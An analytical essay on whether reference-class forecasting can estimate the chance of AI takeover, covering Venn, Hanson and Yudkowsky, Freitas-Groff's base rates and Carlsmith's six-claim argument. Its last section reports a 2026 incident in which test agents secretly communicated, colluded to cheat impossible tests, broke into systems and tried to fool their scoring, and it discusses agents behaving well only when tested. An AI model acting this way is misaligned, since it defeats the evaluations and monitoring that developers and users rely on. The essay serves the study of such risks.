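Even a perfect record of old forecasts would not settle which ones are relevant to an AI takeover. A takeover would be the arrival of a new technology, a disaster that people had warned about, probably a jump in economic growth, and the appearance of something more capable than humans. Past events of these four kinds turned out very differently, so a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing among them. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

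### An Englishman in Madeira

The logician John Venn gave a classic statement of the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*. In the 1876 passage reprinted in *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014), he first recalls the easy case. We know that eight out of ten men aged fifty live eleven more years, and we want to know about John Smith, who is fifty. Venn then supposes that we have only John Smith and must find the right group ourselves.

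Venn's example was deliberately fanciful. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Should John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, go there?

The two figures don't determine the success rate for people who belong to both groups. Suppose 1,000 English people and 100 tuberculosis patients have lived in Madeira, and ten people belong to both groups. Madeira helped 100 of the English and 90 of the patients, and harmed the other ten patients. The ten English patients could all be among those it helped, or they could be the ten it harmed, so their success rate could be 100% or 0%.

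The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that one event can belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014). The usual remedy, also Reichenbach's, is to use the most specific class that has reliable figures. If two classes conflict and nobody has figures for their overlap, his followers draw no conclusion. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that a reasonable conclusion is often possible.

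Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main accounts of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Many philosophers had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster who ignores statistics and gives a personal 10% chance of takeover therefore still faces the problem, because that number depends on which similarities the forecaster takes seriously.

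Reichenbach's remedy, to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, does not help with AI takeover. The narrowest class would be AI systems able to take control from people, and it is empty. Broader classes have members but support conflicting predictions.

### Reference class tennis

In 2010 a writer on the LessWrong forum called taw put belief in the "Singularity", the runaway improvement of AI, in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he contrasted taw's class with one that Robin Hanson had proposed.

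Hanson's reference class consists of rare jumps in the growth rate. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. These three transitions sped growth up by roughly 150, 270 and 57 times. Another jump within that range would make the world economy double every three to fourteen weeks. (Yudkowsky reports Hanson's own estimate as one to two weeks.) But early industrial economies took 58 years to double. If we use that figure instead, the shift from farming to industry sped growth up only about 15 times, and another jump of that size would make the economy double about every year.

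The two classes are compatible because taw counted beliefs that a new world was coming, while Hanson counted events that brought one about, such as farming and the industrial revolution. Hardly anyone predicted those events, so new worlds could have arrived several times even if every prediction of one had failed. taw's class is therefore a reason to distrust people who announce a new world, but much weaker evidence that none will come.

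Others on the forum used ordinary twenty-year periods since 1800 as their reference class. Growth continued at 2–3% a year through scares about coal and food, and through the arrival of flight, nuclear weapons and computers. This is a problem for anyone who cites dismissed technologies as precedents, because an invention nobody expected can arrive without changing the economy's growth rate.

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute *reference class tennis*, because each side answers the other's reference class with one that better suits its own case. To show how easy this is, he offered a class that included the origin of life and the moment when human design began to overtake evolution. If AI belongs to that class, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look absurdly cautious. He argued that whatever happens with AI, people will say afterwards that it obviously resembled the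 class that fits the outcome.

Yudkowsky thinks base rates work when a new case differs from past cases no more than those cases differ from each other. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they correctly said one day before. The new essay was much like the old ones, and Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Self-improving AI, farming and the Book of Daniel differ too much from each other for the method to work.

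This test is good for deciding when a forecaster can stop at the base rate and ignore further argument, but it is too strict for deciding what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky's own use of Wilbur Wright and Fermi would fail it, though he can reply that he needed only a counterexample, not a rate.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation and had spent years answering Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. He thought the real question was how reliable each person's abstractions were, and he asked Yudkowsky to examine how well earlier thinkers had done with ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually shut down discussion, but said he had done so in one post.

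Hanson and Yudkowsky then discussed aliens. Hanson thought past meetings between human societies were the obvious guide to how a meeting with aliens would go, and that people who broadcast signals into space weren't worried enough about one. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't extrapolate the trend of such meetings becoming more peaceful as technology advances, since Hanson expected AIs to trade with people for much the same reason. The same history supports either a more dangerous or a more peaceful forecast, depending on whether one uses its average or its trend.

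### Too many outside views

Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view". He had once recommended the method, but came to think the term had expanded to cover too many things, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and rejecting an idea because it sounded like science fiction. Cotra's forecast based on the brain appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of the term's uses involved a reference class.

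Kokotajlo thought that experiments support using reference classes for predictions like the students', but he worried that people give untested hunches the same authority. He quoted someone who said that we must use the outside view on AI because no one has ever seen an AI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the method would work far better if we had seen many takeoffs.

Yudkowsky predicted that renaming the "outside view" would not help, because people would call the same hunches "reference class forecasting". He proposed saying "analogy" whenever the new case differs more from the old cases than they differ from each other. Another commenter doubted that the distinction is so clear, because even predicting this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years requires judging that this year is similar. A third suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside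 view", which seems the most useful change because it reminds people that there are other outside views.

### Warnings that did not come true

Failed warnings and failed promises belong to different reference classes, though critics of AI often mix them. A promise fails when a technology does not arrive, while a warning usually fails when the technology arrives without causing the predicted disaster. We therefore can't infer how often warnings are wrong from the delays in fusion power.

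In his essay *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker judges the fear of AI "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". The Y2K bug was a fault in programs that stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Officials and programmers had warned of failures in banks, aircraft and power stations. One of Pinker's reasons is that human-level AI was still a long way off. He grants that experts have comically dismissed advances that soon happened, but adds that "this cuts both ways", because experts also expected nuclear-powered cars, underwater cities and colonies on Mars.

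The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* gives a longer list, with ten entries. Five of them (Pandora, Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Frankenstein and the computer HAL) are characters in stories, which predicted nothing. Of the other five, only the population bomb, the exhaustion of resources and the Y2K bug could have failed as forecasts by now, because grey goo needs machines that do not exist and terrorists could still use a suitcase bomb.

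Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, makes a more careful case. It dates popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. This contradicts a claim sometimes made in debates about AI, including by the investor Sarah Guo, that people once thought trains and electricity would end the world. Their fears were of local harm. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded buried cables after a lineman died on overhead wires in 1889.

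According to Landau-Taylor, a scare begins when intellectuals describe a danger that is real at some extreme. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and film-makers drop the caveats. The public loses interest after twenty or thirty years, usually though no one has refuted the original argument. He thinks each of these scares, including the one about AI, rests on an unjustified step from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

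The table sorts the best-known warnings from these writers. It also includes the ozone layer because Pinker names it as a problem the world has dealt with.

| Warning | What happened | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley Baldwin, 1932: the next war will wipe out European civilisation | The war killed about 7% of Europeans, and Europe recovered | Yes |
| Paul Ehrlich, 1968: mass starvation in the 1970s | Famines killed far fewer people than he predicted | Yes |
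| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: growth will reach its limits within a hundred years | Food, metals and fuel are more abundant than in 1972 | Not due until 2072 |
| Pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Rich countries required industry to clean up | Partly prevented |
| Chemicals will destroy the ozone layer | Industry replaced the chemicals | Prevented |
| The Y2K bug will cripple computers | Repairs cost about $100 billion, and little broke | Disputed |
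| Nuclear war will destroy civilisation | No such war has happened | Untested |
| Grey goo will consume living things | Nobody has built the machines | Untested |

Only two of the eight clearly failed. Even these eight can't be used to estimate a rate, because the writers again selected on the outcome, mostly picking warnings that had not come true. A fair sample would include successes too, such as the people in the 1930s whom Landau-Taylor himself credits with foreseeing that bombers would attack whole cities.

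Neither Landau-Taylor nor Pinker claims that the record settles the matter. Landau-Taylor writes that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits and that technology's power to destroy keeps growing. Pinker, in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, calls climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved but describes annihilation by AI as a 21st-century version of the Y2K bug, so he must have some other way to tell these threats apart. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that engineers would test an AI before giving it control. In 2015 he also relied on progress in AI being "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave plenty of time to correct mistakes. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following year, and progress since then has made that premise untenable. His other arguments may still be right, but they are inside-view arguments.

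### Survivors, repairs and counting once

People who take AI takeover seriously have three replies to the record of failed warnings.

If a warning of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Anyone able to check the record will therefore find zero extinctions, whether the danger was large or small, just as a survey of living drivers will never find one who died in a crash, however dangerous the roads are. But the survey would still find drivers with broken bones, and if technology often came close to killing everyone, we should expect to find more disasters that killed a tenth or a half of humanity. This reply also doesn't excuse failed warnings such as Ehrlich's, because many people would have survived a famine to write about it.

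The second reply is that some warnings did not come true because people acted on them. This is clearly true of the ozone layer and of much industrial pollution. Pinker gives good reason to doubt it for the Y2K bug. He points out that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare and had no trouble either, and he compares the programmers who took credit to a man selling elephant repellent. The evidence from unprepared places is not quite fair, because they may have used fewer old programs, or software that someone else had already fixed. But it does suggest that much of the $100 billion spent on preparation was unnecessary. Anyone who says that prevention explains a failed warning should look for similar cases where people did not prepare.

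A third reply is that belief in AI takeover does resemble many false alarms, with its prophets, approaching date and hope of immortality if all goes well, but that this resemblance should lower the estimated probability only once. Suppose someone who has studied the arguments gives takeover a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If 80% of false alarms have these features but only 40% of true ones do, the odds should halve to 1 to 8, or about 11%. Halving the original odds once for each of ten scares on a sceptic's list would give about 1 in 4,100, because it would count the same resemblance ten times. More examples can show more precisely how large the adjustment should be, but they don't justify repeating it.

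The views of specialists may call for an adjustment in the opposite direction. In 2008, when a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the earth, physicists agreed that it was safe. AI researchers have no such agreement about AI, and some of the best-known are giving the warnings. By Reichenbach's rule, the better class is therefore disasters that a large share of the relevant specialists feared. That class includes ozone depletion, climate change and nuclear war, so its record is much less comforting than Pinker's list, but the class is too small to give a reliable rate.

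### Six classes at once

If no single reference class is right, a forecaster can try many. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used dozens of historical statistics in six classes to estimate how likely superhuman AI was to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it would control. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

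| Class | Extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Species more intelligent than earlier ones | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Faulty cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | – |

He combined these in different ways and got estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates for AI control of resources ranged from 5% to 60%. He calls the work rough, and it contains at least one error. The weighted average for AI systems is given as 30.5%, but it can't be lower than the smallest figure he reports for that entry, which is 34.3%.

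Much of the spread comes from his method of averaging. Across all the classes, the ordinary average for extinction is just under 4%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, is about 0.03%. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. The ordinary average depends mostly on the largest estimate, but a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean. Forecasters disagree about which to use, and the choice changes his extinction figure by a factor of more than a hundred.

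The same difficulty arises within the class of intelligent species, because the rate depends on which species are counted. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after humans spread across the continents, though scientists still argue about how much of this was due to the climate. If humans are the only relevant case, the rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff also counts the other great apes as intelligent newcomers, and he knows of no extinctions they caused. Spreading the same extinctions over eight species of great ape gives a rate of 6%, and spreading them over 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

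He also found that humans wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer. He offers this as a loose parallel to worries about a fast take-off, in which AI's abilities would rise very quickly. The parallel is suggestive but limited, because people design AI systems and choose when to deploy them, while the animals had no such control over humans.

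His figures for control need even more caution, because they do not measure takeover. He counts American government spending, about 44% of the economy, as a resource that a "superintelligent" organisation controls, although voters chose the government. An AI that did 60% of the world's work under human direction would score 60% on his measure. He acknowledges that the measure could include outcomes that are good for people, and suggests that the risk of permanent disempowerment lies between his two ranges.

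### Half an extinction

Earlier inventions are the reference class closest to the lists of technologies in this debate, and the mathematics is simple enough to check. Freitas-Groff looked for past inventions that a reasonable person might have feared would wipe out humanity, and none did. Estimating the risk from that record alone would give 0%, which is too confident after a handful of cases.

The standard remedy is to start with a *prior*, an estimate from before looking at the record. He used one called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which works as though we had already seen half an extinction and half a harmless invention. After n real inventions and k extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

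(0.5 + k) / (1 + n)

With no extinctions, the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier inventions that looked threatening. If there were seven, the estimate is 0.5/8, or about 6%. If there were 81, it is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Freitas-Groff's estimates range from 0.6% to 6.3%, depending on how he decides what would have looked threatening and whether he counts single inventions or whole categories, so the result can change without any new evidence about AI.

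The prior matters just as much, because k is zero and the whole numerator therefore comes from the prior. Before any inventions have been observed, the formula gives a 50% risk of extinction, which hardly anyone would accept for an unknown invention. We can start at 10% instead by pretending to have seen a tenth of an extinction and nine-tenths of a harmless invention. Seven harmless inventions then give 1.25% rather than about 11%.

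Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the risk could be before a clean record became very surprising. If each invention has a risk r of being harmful, the chance that all n turn out harmless is (1 − r)ⁿ. With seven inventions, this chance stays above 1% until r reaches about 48%, so seven harmless inventions barely rule out a risk of one in two. With 81, the limit is about 5.5%. Both limits ignore survivorship bias, which would weaken them further because nobody could have recorded an extinction.

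His estimate of how often major inventions transform the world is less fragile, because some inventions have done so. But it still ranges from about 1% to 18%, depending on which inventions he includes.

### Whether any class will do

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class, and that governments should not base policy on estimates of its probability. They place cases on a spectrum according to how clear the choice of reference class is. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Insurers get slightly different figures for car accidents from different sets of data, but the differences are small enough that they can still run a business. The choice is less clear for wars and political crises, and even less clear for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened. They argue that analysts can then only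 choose a class by intuition, and that the resulting number only makes the intuition look scientific.

Freitas-Groff does not dispute that his choices of reference class are subjective. He defends classes as "a start rather than an end", in line with research finding that good forecasters usually begin with a base rate and then adjust it. He argues that some of the many possible classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of their results can show what range is reasonable. On his figures, most classes support neither a probability of extinction above 50% nor dismissing extinction as a one-in-a-billion fantasy.

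Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that none of these numbers is reliable enough to set policy by itself. Freitas-Groff's range partly reflects which classes he thought of and how he averaged them, so the true risk could easily lie outside it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies equally to a sceptic who calculates a low risk from failed warnings, because those are a poor match too. If no class fits, the probability is unknown, and we can't conclude that it is small.

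Freitas-Groff's better defence is that comparing reference classes shows what someone must believe to reach a given probability. Among his figures for extinction by an intelligent rival, only the one based on what humans did to large animals is 50% or higher, so anyone who bases odds that high on history has to explain why AI would treat people as human hunters treated mammoths. Someone who prefers 1 in 10,000 is relying on a class much closer to asteroids and supernovas, and has to explain why a system that pursues goals would be no more dangerous than those natural hazards.

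## From a technology that works to an AI takeover

The cases on both lists concern whether and when a technology arrived. For an AI takeover to happen, the AI must also seek power that people do not want it to have, get that power, and keep it when people try to take it back. The history of flight or fusion provides little evidence about those later steps.

### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the claims are true.

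| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
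| Some AI in use seeks power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing what humanity's future could be worth | 95% | 5.1% |

An AI takeover is humanity's permanent loss of power, and whether that would be a catastrophe is a separate judgement. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant AI. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave people without power, just as humans compete among themselves and leave chimpanzees without it.

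Carlsmith did not trust his numbers much. His overall estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he entered low and high estimates for each claim, the result ranged from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying many steps can also make almost anything look unlikely. Ten claims at 80% each multiply to only 11%, and a cautious person may hesitate to give any claim more than 80%. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple stage fallacy*. Carlsmith checked for it by rewriting his argument with three claims, which again gave about 5%. The check is weak because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. He also treats his estimate as a lower bound, because AI could take power without all six claims being true.

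### How much the precedents can change

Suppose someone gives sufficiently powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving, and all the later steps together a 10% chance. The chance of takeover is then 50% × 10%, or 5%. After reading about Newcomb and Rutherford, this person decides that experts are too quick to dismiss technologies and raises the first probability to 90%. The chance of takeover rises to 9%. Even certainty that the technology will arrive would raise it only to 10%.

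A second reader agrees with the first about how likely powerful AI is to arrive, but gives the later steps a probability of 0.1%. The same historical precedents raise this reader's estimate of takeover from 0.05% to 0.09%. Both readers now think powerful AI is very likely, but their estimates of takeover still differ by a factor of a hundred.

By Carlsmith's figures, becoming certain of the first claim would raise the chance of takeover from 5.4% to 8.3%. The sceptics' list also has a limited effect. If the first reader cuts the chance of arrival from 0.5 to 0.1 because of fusion and flying cars, the chance of takeover falls to 1%, which may still be high enough to worry about.

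This arithmetic treats the probabilities of the later steps as fixed, but they could depend on when the technology arrives. If AI improves slowly, researchers have more time to learn from its misbehaviour. A long delay like fusion's could therefore lower the risk in two ways, by making arrival before 2070 less likely and by making the AI easier to control when it does arrive.

### What earlier inventions did to power

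The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The bomb gave it power, since Japan surrendered within days of the second attack, but not lasting control over any other country. During those four years the Soviet Union helped communist governments take over much of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and its leaders did not want to start another world war to keep their monopoly.

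Rivals might limit a powerful AI in the same way, by copying whatever gave it an advantage. The American leaders' restraint is a less comforting precedent, because they chose it, and an AI with different aims might not make the same choice.

Aircraft spread to rivals even more easily. The US Army bought its first Wright aeroplane in 1909, but American pilots in the First World War flew mostly French and British designs in combat. AlphaGo gained no power. DeepMind retired it from competition in 2017, and it had no means of preventing this. This counts against the simple idea that programs seek more power as they become more capable, but Carlsmith would have expected it, because AlphaGo modelled only a Go board and its stones.

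Other inventions have helped one group take control from another. British steam gunboats helped defeat China in 1842, and European states with modern weapons ruled much of Asia and Africa for generations. In these cases people held the power, and the machines did what they were built to do. No invention has ever taken control for itself, but this is weak evidence about AI if none of the earlier ones could have tried. Freitas-Groff's figures for past inventions have the same weakness.

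### Tools and agents

Carlsmith replies that all these precedents were tools, while the worry about AI concerns *agents*, systems that pursue objectives using a model of the world. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't "trying" to spread. More money, computers or influence would help with almost any objective, so a capable agent with the wrong objective has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them away.

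He is cautious about the popular version of this argument, in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. He points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people design and train AI.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor liken AI to electricity and criticize both utopian and dystopian writers for treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They think people can keep AI under control without technical breakthroughs, using methods that engineers already apply to other risky systems, such as monitoring and access restrictions. They also expect that an AI will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones.

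Carlsmith had already explained why he doubts that this last safeguard is enough. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than people and will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees behave well in the lab, but during a pandemic somebody would put them to work outside the lab. Anyone who refused to use them would fall behind rivals who did. Each new job would give the chimpanzees more opportunities to take what they want without earning it.

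The disagreement is largely about whether good behaviour in small jobs is evidence of good behaviour in large ones. If a bridge has carried ten lorries safely, that is evidence it will carry an eleventh, because a bridge can't behave differently when it is being tested. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when an AI agent can tell a test from real use, since the agent may behave well in tests in order to get the more important job. Narayanan and Kapoor's method is sound for AI systems that can't tell the difference, or that have no aims of their own to hide.

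*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, disputes a different inference. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because gradual change gives people more time to react but doesn't guarantee that they will keep control.

In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, the economist Amar Bhidé argues that AI will develop gradually. He thinks it is less like nuclear weapons than like steam engines, aeroplanes and vaccines, which developed through "a protracted, massively multiplayer game" that nobody could command. This is a good reason to doubt that one laboratory will suddenly leave everyone else behind. But if nobody can command the development of AI, it will also be hard to stop. Carlsmith counts the number of developers as a source of risk, because the more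 of them can build such systems, the more likely it is that at least one will be careless.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. Kelly may be right, but that would not refute Carlsmith's argument. His first claim requires an AI to beat people at some of the tasks that bring power, such as hacking, business or military strategy, but not at every task.

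Kelly's better objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could cure ageing by reading the existing research and thinking about it, because people have not yet done the necessary experiments. Experiments in molecular nanotechnology have been slow, which supports his argument. The argument is strong against a takeover within days using new inventions, but weaker against an AI that gains power over years through money, persuasion and existing computers.

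### Who has to prove what

Each side in this debate tries to make the other prove its case. People who fear a takeover say that experts have often been wrong about what is possible, so nobody should give it a probability of zero. This is sound advice, but any figure above zero is consistent with it, whether 0.0001% or 50%. To estimate the probability, we would need to know how often experts are wrong when they confidently dismiss a technology, and nobody has counted. Suppose they are wrong one time in twenty, and the later steps again have a probability of 0.1. The possibility of expert error then implies a 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, chance of takeover.

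The failed alarms that sceptics cite are a fair reason to start with a lower probability of an AI takeover, but they don't show that any specific argument is wrong. Carlsmith argues, for example, that developers who penalise an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Researchers can test whether a training method has this effect, and past mistaken forecasts, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine, don't help predict the result.

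Carlsmith shares some of the sceptics' suspicion. He writes that visions of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, and that his friends and colleagues are a heavily selected group who mostly share his worry. He tried to allow for both when he chose his probabilities, so a sceptic who lowers his 5% because of past scares risks counting the same doubt twice.

Kelly puts the whole burden of proof on those who believe in an AI takeover. He lists five assumptions behind the takeover story, says none has any evidence, and calls the story "more akin to a religious belief", though he grants that the assumptions might come true later. Some of his doubts have since become harder to maintain. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, says current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse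 On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to say AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then got the billions by ordinary methods. This is a fair objection to the word "magically", but the money made AI more capable and did not show that an AI could hold on to power.

In most fields, the burden of proof depends partly on which mistake would be worse. A drug company, for example, has to show that its medicine is safe. Many people who worry about AI want a similar rule for it, because they think that wrongly treating it as safe would be a permanent mistake.

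### Small chances of permanent loss

People can learn from a disaster they recover from. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. After a permanent takeover, people could no longer apply the lesson.

Small risks also add up when people keep running them. If the chance of takeover in any year is r, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is

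1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century, and a risk of 1% a year to about 63%.

A precaution is worth its cost, on the simplest calculation, if

C < d × L

where C is the cost, d the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability, and L the size of the loss. The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug. If the same sum lowered the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth spending as long as a takeover would cost more than $100 trillion. That is roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and losing control of the future permanently would surely cost more.

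The obvious objection is that this formula would justify any alarm, however small d is, as long as L is large enough. A stranger could demand ten pounds and threaten to destroy a trillion worlds if we refuse, and the formula might require us to pay, since we cannot be certain that he is lying. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. The formula can also support building advanced AI faster, because there is some chance that it would prevent a different permanent disaster.

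This objection defeats arguments that rely only on a nonzero probability and an enormous loss, but not Carlsmith's, because 5% is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fire, which is far less likely in any given year. If his estimate is anywhere near right, ordinary prudence justifies taking the risk seriously, but if it is a million times too high, the size of the loss should not be reason enough to do so. Whether to take the risk seriously therefore depends on the evidence for each step of his argument.

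The wartime physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere set a sensible example, because they calculated the risk before deciding whether to dismiss it or abandon the bomb. A small chance of permanent loss can justify funding an investigation even when it is far too small to justify giving up the technology.

### Direct evidence from 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's claims as questions that researchers could investigate empirically, such as whether AI systems can detect when they are in training. In 2026, the attack on Hugging Face provided evidence about some of the later steps of his argument, and that evidence did not depend on comparisons with aeroplanes.

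The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, and some of the tests were impossible to pass. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to exchange messages and cooperated to cheat, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. No human had told them to do any of this. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization", in a report quoted by The Indian Express'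 *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

In 2021 Carlsmith listed behaviour he would count as a "warning shot", including AI agents breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the way their developers reward them. The Hugging Face agents did the first two and tried to fool the system that scored their tests, which is close to the third. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

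How much this incident should change anyone's estimate depends on how surprising it would be if AI were fairly easy to control. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) that avoiding unintended power-seeking would be much harder than building AI that merely looks safe. Suppose an incident like this is twice as likely if it is much harder than if it isn't. The odds become 4 to 3, or 57%, and the chance of takeover on his figures rises from 5.4% to 7.7%. The factor of two is invented, but the example shows that one relevant observation about a later step can matter almost as much as all the precedents about arrival combined.

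Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much stronger conclusion. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Some readers took her to mean that a takeover could happen within another six months. She later explained that she expects agents to be capable of running in secret inside an AI company within that time, and that a takeover could develop from there as the company handed them more of its work. Her comparison is useful evidence of how alarmed a well-informed person was, but nobody has a way to measure progress towards a takeover. The second half could also be much harder than the first, as it was for driverless cars.

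The agents sought access to other people's computers for a narrow purpose, to cheat on a test. This fits Carlsmith's argument that power is useful for ordinary objectives, but a takeover requires aims that last, and an agent that aims only to pass a test has no use for power afterwards. Motives are also hard to establish. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but METR later investigated and found that they were mostly trying to learn how to fool the scoring. METR still wants independent researchers to find out what drives such behaviour and how training produces it.

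OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* stresses that the models were running without the safeguards used in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype never intended for release. These points should reassure OpenAI's customers more than people worried about takeover, since a company's most capable AI usually runs inside the company before anyone else can use it.

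*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published by Recorded Future, which sells security services, points out that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from human attacks. If better isolation would have stopped them, the incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary engineering can keep AI under control. But OpenAI knew it was testing hacking ability and still did not isolate the agents well enough, and safeguards are of limited use if the companies that need them most do not apply them properly.

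The harm was also tiny by Carlsmith's standard. His fourth claim requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and he saw a big gap between even that and the loss of all human power. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, apparently related to the tests, and had not altered its public models.

People did regain control, though slowly. The Indian Express reports that the agents broke through various systems for two months before anyone understood what they were doing. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of that period. The investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyze them. METR's chief scientist said the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, and the investigators were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied.

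OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", slowed some of its research and promised stronger isolation and monitoring. Carlsmith hoped for this kind of correction. He noted that people have held back from dangerous technologies before, and that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further by 2021 than they did. But he thought warnings might not be enough, and cited climate change as an example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and agreed about the problem in the 1980s, but governments have not solved it.

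With AI, developers may find it hard to tell whether they have corrected the problem. Punishing the behaviour they can see may change it without changing the objective behind it, and a more capable agent will be better at predicting what they will catch. If there are fewer incidents like the one at Hugging Face over the next few years, the reason could be that AI systems have become safer or just more careful about when they misbehave.
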